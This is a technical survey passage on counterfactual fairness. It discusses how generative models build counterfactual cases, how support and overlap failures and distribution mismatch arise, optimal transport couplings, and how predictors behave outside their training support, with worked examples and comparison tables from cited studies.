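The errors are percentages of the colour scale. Resampling helped much more when every combination of digit and colour occurred at least occasionally. A generator has a training support just as a predictor does, and reweighting the data cannot add combinations that are missing from the data.

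Image generators can also strengthen attributes that nobody asked them to change, a fault called attribute amplification. Researchers first observed it in VAEs that they had fine-tuned against an attribute classifier. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, found a separate cause in diffusion models. Left to themselves, these models often respond too weakly to a changed attribute, so users apply guidance, which amounts to sampling from

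p_ω(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)^ω.

Here x is the image, c is the list of all its attributes, and ω is the guidance weight. A weight above 1 favours images in which the attributes are unusually obvious. But c includes the attributes that should not change. If the user asks for an older version of a smiling woman, the same weight also strengthens "smiling" and "woman". In Xia and colleagues' examples, adding a smile also made a person look older and gave them glasses, and changing the tissue density in a mammogram added circular skin markers.

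Their fix splits the attributes into those the intervention should affect and those it shouldn't, and gives each group its own guidance weight. They measured the change in how well a classifier recognised each attribute, in points of AUC (50 is chance, 100 is perfect). When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, AUC for attributes that should have stayed the same rose by 10.7 points with ordinary guidance and 9.0 with a hierarchical VAE. With separate weights it rose by 0.6, while AUC for the requested sex rose by 7.6.

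The method in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) raised recognition of a requested smile in photographs of faces by 12.9 points and recognition of maleness by 3.0. With separate weights, recognition of the smile rose by 13.1 points and recognition of maleness fell by 1.5.

The repair needs no retraining, but the modeller again needs a causal graph to know which attributes should stay fixed. It also assumes that the two groups of attributes are independent given the partly noised image. The repair gives the network attribute lists with some entries blank, although the lists used in training were always complete or entirely blank. Xia and colleagues saw no harm from this mismatch but expect it could matter with more groups or stronger weights.

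### Recomputing the case

Even with the right background factors and the right attribute value, a generator can produce the wrong counterfactual. A decoder that cannot reproduce fine detail returns a blurred average of the images compatible with the code it receives. An adversarial generator can produce outputs that its discriminator cannot distinguish from real data, yet cover only some of the kinds of case that exist. If a person's true counterfactual is of a missing kind, the generator substitutes a more common one.

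Finite data add error even when the form of the equation is known and there is only one number to estimate, far fewer than in a flexible network. Suppose an analyst estimates the shift in the running example from the average scores of 100 people in each group, with a standard error of about 0.04. An estimate of 1.04 makes the counterpart of 0.4 equal to 1.44 and raises the best prediction from 3.14 to 3.43.

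*Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows how much generators differ. It compares three VAEs and three GANs trained on scans from a study of Alzheimer's disease, which supplied 4,578 scans of 1,511 people. Each model had to change the volume of one brain region, and a segmentation program measured the result. Lower values are better in every column.

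| Model | Composition error, 1 pass | Composition error, 10 passes | Distance from real scans (FID) | Error in frontal-lobe volume | Error in ventricle volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.115 | 0.143 | 9.09 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.03 | 0.065 | 0.082 |
| VAE with a linear model for each region's effect | 0.030 | 0.097 | 0.31 | 0.055 | 0.104 |
| GAN | 0.245 | 0.409 | 70.85 | 0.077 | 0.189 |
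| GAN with fine-tuned encoder | 0.435 | 0.596 | 51.87 | 0.119 | 0.198 |
| Hierarchical GAN | 0.175 | 0.175 | 8.15 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

FID compares the distributions of image features in real and generated scans, and the volumes are on a scale from −1 to 1. The plain VAE matched the requested volumes most accurately but blurred the anatomy. The hierarchical VAE preserved the anatomy almost perfectly but matched the requested volumes less accurately, much as with the faces. The GANs mostly failed to preserve the individual's anatomy.

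All six generators also changed regions they were not meant to change. When the target was the frontal lobe, for example, the unintended changes in other regions were larger than the error on the frontal lobe itself. Sun and colleagues attribute this to poor modelling of how brain structures depend on one another. Their causal graph has no arrows between regions, so it treats these changes as errors, although a real change in one region may be accompanied by changes elsewhere.

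After training the models on people aged 55 to 96, they also ran them on people aged 12 to 28. The plain VAE's ventricle error rose from 0.028 to 0.488 and the hierarchical GAN's from 0.112 to 0.443, while the hierarchical VAE's stayed at 0.082. The plain VAE was thus the best generator within the training population but the worst for this request outside it.

That benchmark does not include flows or diffusion models. Xing and colleagues compared both with a hierarchical VAE on chest X-rays. They changed the view (whether the beam enters from the front or the back) and checked whether classifiers still identified the patient's recorded sex and whether there was fluid around the lungs.

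| Model | Requested view recognised | Sex preserved | Fluid status preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical VAE | 97.6% | 73.4% | 70.6% |
| Diffusion | 95.7% | 95.3% | 75.9% |
| Flow on full images | 98.4% | 93.1% | 76.2% |
| RadCF (flow on compressed images) | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.6% |

All four changed the view reliably, but the hierarchical VAE often changed the apparent sex as well. About a quarter of the images no longer matched the patient's recorded fluid status, which is worrying for medical use, though some of those mismatches may be the classifier's mistakes. RadCF's compression also makes it somewhat worse at composition and reversibility. No kind of generator is best at everything, and someone auditing a diagnostic model for sex bias would want a different one from someone who mainly needs sharp images.

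### Making counterfactuals agree with the population

One repair uses a law that connects individual counterfactuals to the whole population. Take everybody's record, generate each person's counterpart with the attribute set to a′, and pool the results. The pool must have the distribution that would arise if an intervention gave everyone a′. If nothing confounds the attribute, this is simply the distribution of real cases with that value:

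E over (x, a) of P(X_{A←a′} | x, a) = P(X | A = a′).

A causal model with a perfect abduction step satisfies the law automatically. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) notes that a learned model may violate it because of errors in the inferred background factors. The paper uses a neural causal model, in which a network replaces each equation. One network, M(a, u), produces the features from the attribute a and random noise u. Another infers the noise from a person's record and can return a whole distribution, so the method doesn't require invertible equations.

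To compare distributions they use a kernel, which implicitly turns each case into a long list of features, Φ(x). With a suitable kernel, two distributions are equal exactly when their average feature lists are equal. Ordinary least squares finds the conditional mean of an outcome, and applying it to Φ(x) finds the average feature list for each attribute value, and so the conditional distribution. The loss for the generating network is

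(1/n) Σᵢ ‖ (1/q) Σⱼ Φ(M(aᵢ, uᵢⱼ)) − Φ(xᵢ) ‖²,

which compares q generated cases with each real one. Three further terms complete the training:

- A posterior loss makes the inferred noise, together with the real records, match the noise and records that the model itself produces.
- A consistency loss enforces the law about pooled counterparts.
- An optional near-world penalty keeps each counterpart close to the original record, for cases where several models fit equally well.

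In the running example, the consistency loss would penalize the faulty generator that adds 1.5 but not the mirror generator. The near-world penalty, with the plain distance that Kher and colleagues use, doesn't distinguish the mirror generator from the shift, because the average distance between a person in group 0 and their counterpart is 1 under both. Squared distance would distinguish them, since its average is 1 under the shift and 1.33 under the mirror generator.

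The experiments used 5,000 synthetic insurance records and about 2,000 real records on crime. The paper reports a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than with an earlier method's fairness measure. Both sides of that comparison used the new generator and differed only in the fairness penalty, so the result supports the penalty but doesn't show how much the consistency loss improves the counterfactuals.

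### Doubly robust generators

Other repairs try to make the generated data accurate only for the population as a whole, not for each individual. In *DoubleGen*, Luedtke and Fukumizu (2025) ask what outcomes would look like if everybody received the same intervention. If doctors gave a scarce treatment mainly to the sickest patients, a generator trained only on treated patients would make the treatment look worse than it is. They test their method on photographs of celebrities, asking how the whole collection would look if everyone smiled. Women appear in 65% of the smiling photographs but 58% of all photographs, so a generator trained only on smiling faces produces too many women.

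DoubleGen corrects this with two auxiliary models. An outcome model generates a smiling photograph Ỹ for a person with given features. A propensity model estimates the probability that such a person smiles. For each person in the data, the final generator's usual loss ℓ becomes

w · [ℓ(Y) − ℓ(Ỹ)] + ℓ(Ỹ),

where Y is the real photograph, and w is one divided by the estimated probability if the person is smiling and zero otherwise.

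If the outcome model is right, real and generated smiling photographs of similar people have the same average loss. The bracket then averages to zero, so errors in w don't bias the estimate. If the propensity model is right, w averages to 1 among similar people, so the two terms in ℓ(Ỹ) cancel on average. This leaves the loss on the real smiling photographs, weighted to represent everybody. The method is called doubly robust because only one of the two models needs to be right.

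In practice both auxiliary models are usually somewhat wrong, but the method still helps. Luedtke and Fukumizu prove that the models add an error term proportional to the product of their squared errors. If each model's error is 0.1, that product is 0.0001, whereas the squared error of one model alone is 0.01. The guarantee assumes that the recorded features capture all confounding and that everyone's probability of smiling is above some positive minimum.

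They then deliberately misspecified the auxiliary models by training them to overrepresent dark-haired people. The scores below are distances between generated and target photographs, scaled so that training only on smiling faces scores 1.

| Auxiliary model that is wrong | Outcome model only | Weighting only | DoubleGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Outcome model | 1.90 | | 0.86 |
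| Propensity model | | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Both | | | 1.01 |

DoubleGen helps very little when both models are correct but a lot when only the outcome model is wrong. When both are wrong, it does no better on this measure than ignoring confounding.

*Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from yes-or-no interventions to doses and other interventions with many possible values. Dividing by an estimated probability becomes unstable when each value is rare, so the paper's method, ADIGen, learns the weights directly by Riesz regression. It also penalises patterns that differ between environments such as hospitals, on the assumption that some summary of the features and the intervention predicts the outcome equally well everywhere. Kim and colleagues prove a bound with the same product of errors, plus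 a term for the error from estimating the penalty. The support for the method is theoretical, and its practical gain over DoubleGen is still unknown.

Neither DoubleGen nor ADIGen can supply the law-school applicant's male counterpart. Nothing confounds the attribute in the running example, so DoubleGen would have nothing to correct and would just reproduce the scores of group 1. The method avoids choosing between the shift and mirror models, but it does not determine whether the person with 0.4 has a counterpart with 1.4 or 1.6, and both total effect and plug-in counterfactual fairness depend on that value. Luedtke and Fukumizu can also condition on some recorded features, which narrows the population to people who share those features but still does not use a person's own outcome.

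The two kinds of repair could work together. The consistency loss of Kher and colleagues requires the population's distribution under the intervention. When the attribute is confounded, real cases with the value set by the intervention no longer represent that distribution, but a doubly robust generator could supply it.

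## When generated cases differ from the people in the data

The predictor in the law-school example was trained on records of real men. Its predictions for generated men are easier to trust if the generated records look like the real ones. A correct generator produces such records as long as the background factors are independent of the attribute.

### Why true counterfactuals should look like real cases

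Write F(u, a) for the features that the causal model gives a person with background factors u and attribute value a. In the running example, F(u, a) = u + a. The true counterfactual of someone in group 0 is F(U, 1), computed with that person's own U. If U is independent of A, then

P(F(U, 1) | A = 0) = P(F(U, 1)) = P(F(U, 1) | A = 1) = P(X | A = 1).

Independence gives the first two equalities, because a person's group then carries no information about U. The last equality holds because members of group 1 already have A = 1, so F(U, 1) is their observed record. The true counterfactuals of group 0 therefore have the same distribution as the real members of group 1. In the running example, both are spread evenly between 1 and 2.

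De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, prove this for causal models without cycles, provided that no feature causes the attribute and no hidden cause links the two. The proof does not require invertibility, but it applies only to whole groups. They stress that matching individuals still requires the causal model.

The equality depends on a condition that statisticians call ignorability, which a randomised trial guarantees. If doctors assign a treatment by coin flip, the treated patients show how the untreated ones would have looked with treatment. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) explain that for the law-school data, the condition means that the male applicants, had they been born female, would as a group have looked just like the real female applicants.

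A learned generator can break the equality even when the condition holds. Zhou and colleagues call this a distribution shift, because the predictor learned from real members of group 1 and now receives generated ones whose distribution differs (the distribution mismatch).

### How many generated cases leave the support

The faulty generator that adds 1.5 gives everyone in group 0 with a score above 0.5 a counterpart above 2, so half the generated cases fall outside the training support. The person with a score of 0.4 gets 1.9, which is wrong but inside the support, and a person with 0.8 gets 2.3, which is outside. In general, if a generator overshoots the true shift by d, for d up to 1, a share d of group 0's counterparts fall outside the support. For the analyst who estimated the shift as 1.04, that share would be 4%.

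Generated cases can have the wrong distribution and still fall within the training support. Suppose a generator pulls its outputs towards the average and returns 1.25 + x/2. The generated scores then run from 1.25 to 1.75, where the training data contain many real cases, so the data still determine the best prediction at every generated score.

The sharp limits on scores in the running example are a simplification. If U followed a normal distribution, every score would be possible in both groups, and no generated score would be strictly outside the support. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) treats sparse data in a region as a practical problem rather than a structural one, but for a predictor fitted to a finite sample, sparse data can be nearly as bad as a structural problem.

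Real features often have limits. De Lara and colleagues applied a linear causal model to the records of Black and white law students. To change race, the model shifts every student's college grade and exam score by fixed amounts, and some generated students had college grades above the maximum of 4.0.

When cases have several features, a generated case can fall outside the training support even if each of its values is ordinary on its own. For example, if two scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.32. A generator that wrongly raises one score by 1 shifts this difference by about three standard deviations, into a region with almost no real cases. If the scores were uncorrelated, the same error would shift the difference by only 0.7 standard deviations.

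### When a perfect generator leaves the support

Suppose a remedial course admits only people with scores of 1.5 or less. Everyone in group 0 qualifies, but in group 1 only people with U of 0.5 or less do, so the real scores of group 1 participants run from 1 to 1.5. U and A are independent in the population but dependent among participants.

Even a perfect generator adds 1 to the score of a participant from group 0. A participant with a score of 0.8 has a true counterfactual with a score of 1.8, whom the course would have turned away. The same is true for half of group 0, so half of the group's true counterfactuals match no real person in the data. Group 1 doesn't have this problem, because its counterfactuals score between 0 and 0.5, where group 0 has many members.

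Fawkes and colleagues argue that fairness datasets commonly have this problem because the people in them have been selected in some way. Some men who applied to law school might never have taken the entrance exam had they been born female, so their true counterparts have no exam score. Assuming that birth sex is close to random in the general population, they prove that a causal model with independent background factors can give the right counterfactuals for the selected people only if selection meets a strict condition. Each person's chance of entering the data, divided by the average chance in their group, must be the same under both values of the attribute. In the remedial course, a person with U = 0.8 has a ratio of 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1, which violates the condition.

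Sometimes the data show that this condition fails. Suppose women enter a dataset at r times the rate of men, with r below 1. The condition then implies that no woman's chance of entering can exceed r, whatever her features. In the Adult dataset, an extract of 48,842 people from 1994 US census data, r is about 0.48. But the compilers used fixed rules, such as requiring working hours above zero, so any woman in the census data who met the rules was certain to be included. So no causal model with independent background factors can give the correct counterfactuals for sex in this dataset. Fawkes and colleagues warn that a dataset without a visible violation may still break the condition. They leave race out of the analysis because it is correlated from birth with factors such as family education and neighbourhood, which makes independence implausible even without selection.

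Researchers in causal inference call the missing requirement overlap or positivity. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) writes it as 0 < e(x) < 1, where e(x) is the probability of treatment among people with covariates x. If the attribute is the treatment and U is the covariate, the remedial course has e(0.8) = 0. A gap can also arise by chance in a small sample, which *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) calls a stochastic violation. More data would fill a chance gap, but not the one in the remedial course.

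Overlap gets harder to satisfy as the number of covariates grows. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) explains that a richer set of covariates makes hidden causes less of a concern but also comes closer to predicting the treatment perfectly for some people. The same problem arises when a generator infers many background factors from a photograph, since some of them may nearly reveal the attribute.

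*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats hair length as correlated with a person's visible sex characteristics but not caused by them. On that assumption, the counterfactual of a long-haired woman is a long-haired man, and photographs of such men are rarer. Jung and colleagues used an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in celebrity photographs, had human annotators remove the poor edits, and tested classifiers that detect blond hair. Training a classifier to give the same answer for a photograph and its edited version cut the share of predictions that changed with sex from 10.3% to 2.5%. But the largest gap in prediction rates between men and women with the same true label rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points. Jung and colleagues attribute this increase to features like hair length, which the edit leaves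 unchanged and the classifier can still use.

### Distribution mismatch and pairing error

An analyst of the remedial course sees scores from 0 to 1 in group 0 and from 1 to 1.5 in group 1. The attribute may add 1 while the groups differ in U, or the groups may have the same U while the attribute turns a score of x into 1 + x/2. Researchers studying treatments can check overlap directly when they have recorded the covariates. Here U is inferred, so the check depends on which explanation is right.

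The table compares generators in the original population and in the remedial course, assuming in both that the attribute really adds 1. Every generator starts from group 0.

| Population | Generator's output | Outside the support | Distribution mismatch | Average distance from the true counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x + 1 | 0% | No | 0 |
| Original | 2 − x (mirror image) | 0% | No | 0.5 |
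| Original | x + 1.5 | 50% | Yes | 0.5 |
| Remedial course | x + 1 | 50% | Yes | 0 |
| Remedial course | 1 + x/2 | 0% | No | 0.25 |

In the original population, U and A are independent, so if the distribution of generated cases differs from that of the people in the data, at least some people have the wrong counterpart. Even if the distributions match, everyone could still have the wrong one. In the remedial course, though, the correct generator produces a mismatch, and the generator that removes it gives almost everyone the wrong counterpart.

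Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical disability that halves the hours a person can study. Someone who has the disability and still earns good enough grades to apply to law school would probably have been an outstanding applicant without it. A generator that matches the two groups of applicants would instead turn a typical applicant with the disability into a typical applicant without it, so it would not correct for the difficulty the applicant overcame.

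### Tests for a mismatch

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of cases, here the generated cases and the real members of the target group, could have come from the same distribution. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average feature lists of the two sets under a kernel, much like the training loss of Kher and colleagues. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, point out that the user must choose the representation in advance and that the result is in units that are hard to interpret.

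Their alternative is to train a classifier to separate the two sets and measure its accuracy on cases held back from training. If the distributions are the same, accuracy stays near 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n for n test cases. For the generator that adds 1.5, the best possible classifier labels scores below 1.5 as real and scores above 2 as generated, and guesses in between, so it is right 75% of the time. With 100 test cases the standard deviation is 5 points, so the mismatch is obvious.

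Smaller errors are much harder to detect. For the generator that adds 1.04, a classifier can reach at most 52% accuracy, and the test needs about 1,700 held-out cases to have an even chance of detecting the mismatch at the 5% significance level. A more flexible classifier can pick up subtler differences but needs more training data, which leaves fewer cases for the test.

The classifier's predicted probabilities also show where the two sets differ. In the running example, they would identify the people whose counterparts score above 2. But with images, a classifier might separate the sets by faint traces of editing that have no effect on the predictor.

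Other measures score fidelity and diversity separately. Fidelity is the share of generated cases that resemble real ones, and diversity is the share of real cases that the generated ones cover. On an ideal measure, the generator that adds 1.5 would score 50% for both, while the blurring generator would score 100% for fidelity and 50% for diversity. Low fidelity, rather than low diversity, suggests that some generated cases fall outside the support.

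Researchers estimate these shares from distances between neighbouring cases. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) found that earlier measures were sensitive to outliers and could fail to show that two identical distributions match, and proposed density and coverage as replacements. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) adds authenticity, the share of generated cases that are not copies of training cases. But *Position* (2025) reports that all current fidelity and diversity measures, including these newer ones, fail many basic sanity checks. An auditor should therefore test a measure on generators with known faults before relying on it.

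A cruder check is whether a generated case falls inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all of the data. *Everything all at once* (2025) explores this check for mixtures of pollutants. In the running example, it flags a score of 2.3 but misses gaps in the middle of the data. If real members of group 1 scored either below 1.2 or above 1.8, a generated score of 1.5 would be inside the hull even though no real case was near it.

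Like the realism tests for images, these checks cannot detect the mirror-image generator. They would also all flag the perfect generator in the remedial course. That flag helps someone decide whether to trust the predictions, but it is not evidence that the generator is wrong.

### Local support and counterfactual explanations

The distance from a generated case to its nearest real neighbours can be used to check each person's case separately. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, use such a distance to study counterfactual explanations, which differ from causal counterfactuals. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that alters a model's prediction. If a school rejects someone in group 0 with a score of 0.4, the explanation might be that a score of 0.6 would have been enough. The person's causal counterpart is in group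 1 and has a score of 1.4, whatever the school's predictor outputs for that case.

Gemou and colleagues used pretrained networks to turn images and texts into vectors, and trained linear classifiers on the vectors. Starting from each case, they searched within a fixed distance for a point where the prediction changed. They measured local support at that point by the distance to the 20th-nearest example of the new class. A change in prediction could be supported, meaning that examples of the new class were nearby, or unsupported.

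Accuracy on real cases is a poor guide to how a predictor behaves on the modified cases near them. Two networks for handwritten digits differed by about one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in how often the search succeeded. For film reviews, retraining only the linear classifier on the same vectors left accuracy almost unchanged but moved the success rate by up to 33 points. Distance to the classifier's decision boundary predicted much of this variation, and adding local support improved the prediction.

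The support measure also applies to causal counterfactuals. If 100 real members of group 1 have scores spread evenly between 1 and 2, the fifth-nearest real score is about 0.03 from a generated score of 1.9 and about 0.34 from one of 2.3. The measure would flag 2.3 but not 1.9, although both are wrong by 0.5. Gemou and colleagues also caution that neighbour distances are imperfect proxies for the data distribution and can depend on sample size and class balance. A vector near real ones may not correspond to a plausible image or text.

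### Generators that match the groups by construction

De Lara and colleagues propose generators that avoid the mismatch from the start. They use a coupling, which pairs members of one group with members of the other so that the partners reproduce both groups' distributions exactly. There are usually infinitely many couplings, and random pairing is one of them, so the user needs a rule for choosing. They recommend optimal transport, which minimises the average squared distance between partners:

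minimise E[‖X − T(X)‖² | A = 0], where T(X) must have the distribution of X in group 1.

With one feature, optimal transport keeps each person's rank, so it gives the correct x + 1 in the running example. With several features, it accounts for how the features vary together. De Lara and colleagues applied it to body measurements of 260 women and 247 men. It gave a man of 190 cm and 80 kg a female counterpart of 177 cm and 59 kg. Matching the ranks of height and weight separately produced counterparts that were not representative of the real women.

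The match is exact only if the distributions are known. For the law-school data, De Lara and colleagues estimated the transport from 800 students in each group, and some students with unusual records got poor counterparts.

Optimal transport also gives the true pairing only under further conditions. De Lara and colleagues prove that it does so if the background factors are independent of the attribute, the causal model is invertible, and the true map between groups is the gradient of a convex function. This covers linear models in which the attribute moves everyone by the same amount. It excludes some simple alternatives, such as

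X₁ = U₁

X₂ = A·X₁² + U₂.

The true counterfactual of (x₁, x₂) in group 0 is (x₁, x₂ + x₁²). The optimal transport map here must be a gradient, which requires the effect of x₁ on the second output to equal the effect of x₂ on the first. In the true map those effects are 2x₁ and 0, so optimal transport gives a different pairing, which reproduces the real group just as well. The choice of distance is an assumption. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) moves probability between background factors instead of observed cases, and likewise calls its transport objective a modelling choice.

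Users who are free to choose a coupling can also abuse that freedom by choosing one that makes an unfair rule look fair. Suppose a school accepts members of group 0 who score above 0.5 and members of group 1 who score below 1.5, which selects the stronger half of group 0 and the weaker half of group 1. The rule counts as counterfactually fair under the mirror-image pairing, because everyone gets the same decision as their counterpart, but under the true pairing nearly everyone gets the opposite decision. De Lara and colleagues prove that for any classifier that accepts both groups at equal rates, there is a coupling under which it counts as counterfactually fair. They conclude that users must be able to justify their choice of coupling.

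De Lara and colleagues think the attribute is almost always independent of the background factors in fairness problems. Fawkes and colleagues disagree, and their position is stronger for datasets of applicants, employees or borrowers, because selection into those groups can easily depend on both. In the remedial course example, optimal transport would give the person with 0.8 a counterpart with 1.4 instead of 1.8, and that counterpart would pass every test for a mismatch.

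A newer method, from *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026), applies transport to the predictions and generates no features. It ranks a student's predicted grade among students of the same group and the same underlying ability, then replaces the prediction with the weighted average of the groups' predictions at that rank. The predictor takes only real records as input, so no generated case can fall outside its support. But the method assumes that ability is independent of the attribute and that a known function recovers it from the record. It also requires members of both groups at every level of ability, and the remedial course fails this requirement because it has nobody from group 1 with U above 0.5.

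## What a predictor does outside its training support

The faulty generator maps the person in group 0 with a score of 0.8 to a counterpart with a score of 2.3, which is outside the training support. A predictor still returns a number for this counterpart, and that number depends on the type of model and how it was trained.

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) point out in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that the data define the conditional mean only within the support. Nobody in group 1 scores 2.3, so there is nobody to average over. The training loss covers only the training cases, so changing the predictions above 2 doesn't affect it. All predictors that agree between 1 and 2 are therefore equally good under ERM.

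### What data from inside the window can settle

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* gives a limit on how well any analysis of the training data can choose between two candidate processes. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the two over the training inputs. One of them produces n observations, with normal noise of standard deviation σ, and a test T must name the right one. Then for every possible test,

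min over k = 1, 2 of P(T names process k when k is true) ≤ Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In words, under at least one of the two processes, the test's chance of being right is no higher than the right-hand side. If ε is a hundredth of σ, the limit is 52% with 100 observations and 69% with 10,000. With a million it is so close to 100% that it no longer restricts anything. But if the two processes agree exactly inside the window, the limit is 50% however much data there is. Cross-validation counts as a test of this kind, because its held-out cases come from the same window.

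The paper also trained a network on the sine function between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. It compared two choices of input, the raw x and the pair (sin x, cos x), and repeated the comparison with TabPFN, a pretrained network for tabular data. The errors below are relative to the average size of the target, so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%.

| Model | Input | Error inside the window | Error outside |
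|---|---|---|---|
| Network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Network | sin x, cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin x, cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The second kind of input works because sine and cosine repeat. Every test case has the same pair of values as some point in the training window, so the model no longer has to extrapolate. But this assumes that the process is periodic. One ninth-degree polynomial stays within about 1.1% of the sine function inside the window and diverges outside it. If that polynomial had been the true function, the network with periodic inputs would have been off by 99.8%.

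These data contain no noise, so the limit above does not apply and the two functions can in principle be distinguished. Even so, a good fit inside the window is a poor guide to accuracy outside it. In a related test with several periodic inputs, features with a frequency 10% too low had a smaller error than the correct features inside the window (0.004 against 0.008) but a much larger error outside it (0.258 against 0.008).

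A model with the right features can also fail if it extrapolates from them incorrectly. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a linear function of the logarithms of its distance from the star and the star's mass. The paper fitted models to 1,881 planets orbiting within half the distance between the Earth and the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms had a test error of 3.8%. A neural network given the same logarithms had a test error of 60.9%, although it had fitted the nearer planets about equally well.

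### How different models continue past the data

A nearest-neighbour predictor returns the average outcome of the k training cases closest to the input:

f(x) = (1/k) Σ yᵢ, summed over the k nearest cases.

A nearest-neighbour predictor averages the outcomes of the training cases closest to the input. A decision tree splits the inputs into regions and returns the average outcome in the input's region, and a random forest averages many trees. *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025) writes all three as averages of training outcomes. Above the highest training score, the nearest cases and the region stop changing, so the prediction stays flat. If 100 members of group 1 have scores spread evenly between 1 and 2, the five nearest neighbours give about 8.7 for a score of 2.1, 2.3 or 10.

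Tree-based models can fail for reasons besides a flat tail. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) investigates why flexible models, some of them tree-based, responded too little in a policy counterfactual. Errors at the edge of the data were largest for gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, and much smaller for random forests. Over the range that the policy question covered, these errors were too small to be the only cause of the weak response.

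Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces, and the outermost piece continues indefinitely. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the function's slope approaches a constant along any direction from the origin, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. The proof covers two-layer networks of unlimited width, trained by gradient descent in tiny steps. In experiments with other widths and depths, predictions became almost perfectly linear as soon as the inputs left the training range.

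A ReLU network therefore can't follow most curves beyond its data. Xu and colleagues proved that it can recover a linear function if the training data include cases in every direction from the origin. When they restricted some inputs to one sign, the errors were much larger. College grades and exam scores are never negative, so their proof would not cover a network trained on the raw records, even if the true relationship were linear.

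Predictions outside the training range behave differently with other units. The network in the sine experiment used tanh units, which level off for large inputs, and its predictions levelled off too. GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, approach zero on one side and a straight line on the other, but Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, found that a GELU network's predictions diverged on both sides.

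Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer to a standard size, can stop this growth. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single normalisation layer keeps the expected prediction of a very wide trained network within a finite bound, however far the input is from the data. For networks without one, they could construct a dataset that makes the predictions grow without limit. The bound can be loose and does not guarantee accuracy. It also depends on the training process, because even with layer normalisation, some weights reach the lowest possible training loss and still give unbounded predictions.

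Deep networks for images and text often behave differently again, with predictions that drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports this drift across eight datasets, with inputs such as rotated digits and noisy photographs. The constant is the single answer that would give the lowest average training loss if the model ignored its input. For squared error this is the average outcome in the training data, and for classification it is the frequency of each class.

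Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the way training aligns each layer's weights with the patterns that training cases produce. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed terms dominate the output. These terms come close to the best constant prediction. They also found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to mislead the network.

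This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' result, which concerns inputs that grow without limit in one direction. A rotated digit has the same range of pixel values as an upright one but a different pattern. For a predictor of grades, the drift would be easy to overlook, because an average grade looks like an ordinary prediction. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the loss so that the best constant prediction is a cautious one. In their example, a correct classification scores 1 point, an error scores −4 and abstaining scores 0. A network trained on these rewards tends to abstain when the input is unfamiliar.

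Pretrained models are harder to categorize. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* describes TabPFN as staying within the range of the training outcomes. *TabularMath* (2026) found that a newer version, v2.5, partly follows outcomes beyond that range. Across 100 families of arithmetic problems in table form, its median R² outside the range was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect fit. Always predicting the largest training outcome gave −1.67, and the other eight methods for tabular data all had negative medians. But TabPFN v2.5 answered only 7.8% of the queries outside the range correctly.

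### Three predictions for a score of 2.3

Suppose three predictors all return x³ + x − 1 for members of group 1 with scores between 1 and 2, and differ only for scores above 2.

| Continuation above 2 | Calculation at 2.3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The same formula | 2.3³ + 2.3 − 1 | 13.47 |
| A straight line with the slope at 2 | 9 + 13 × 0.3 | 12.9 |
| Flat | the value at 2 | 9 |

All three have the same training loss, and on training inputs no test can tell any two of them apart with more than 50% accuracy. The straight line represents an idealised ReLU network. A real one would approximate the curve with linear pieces, and if the last piece ran from 1.8 to 2, the network would predict about 12.6.

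The person's true counterpart has a score of 1.8, and at that score the data determine the best prediction, 6.63. The flat tail comes closest to 6.63, even though it is the worst continuation of the formula, because the predictor's error happens to offset part of the generator's error.

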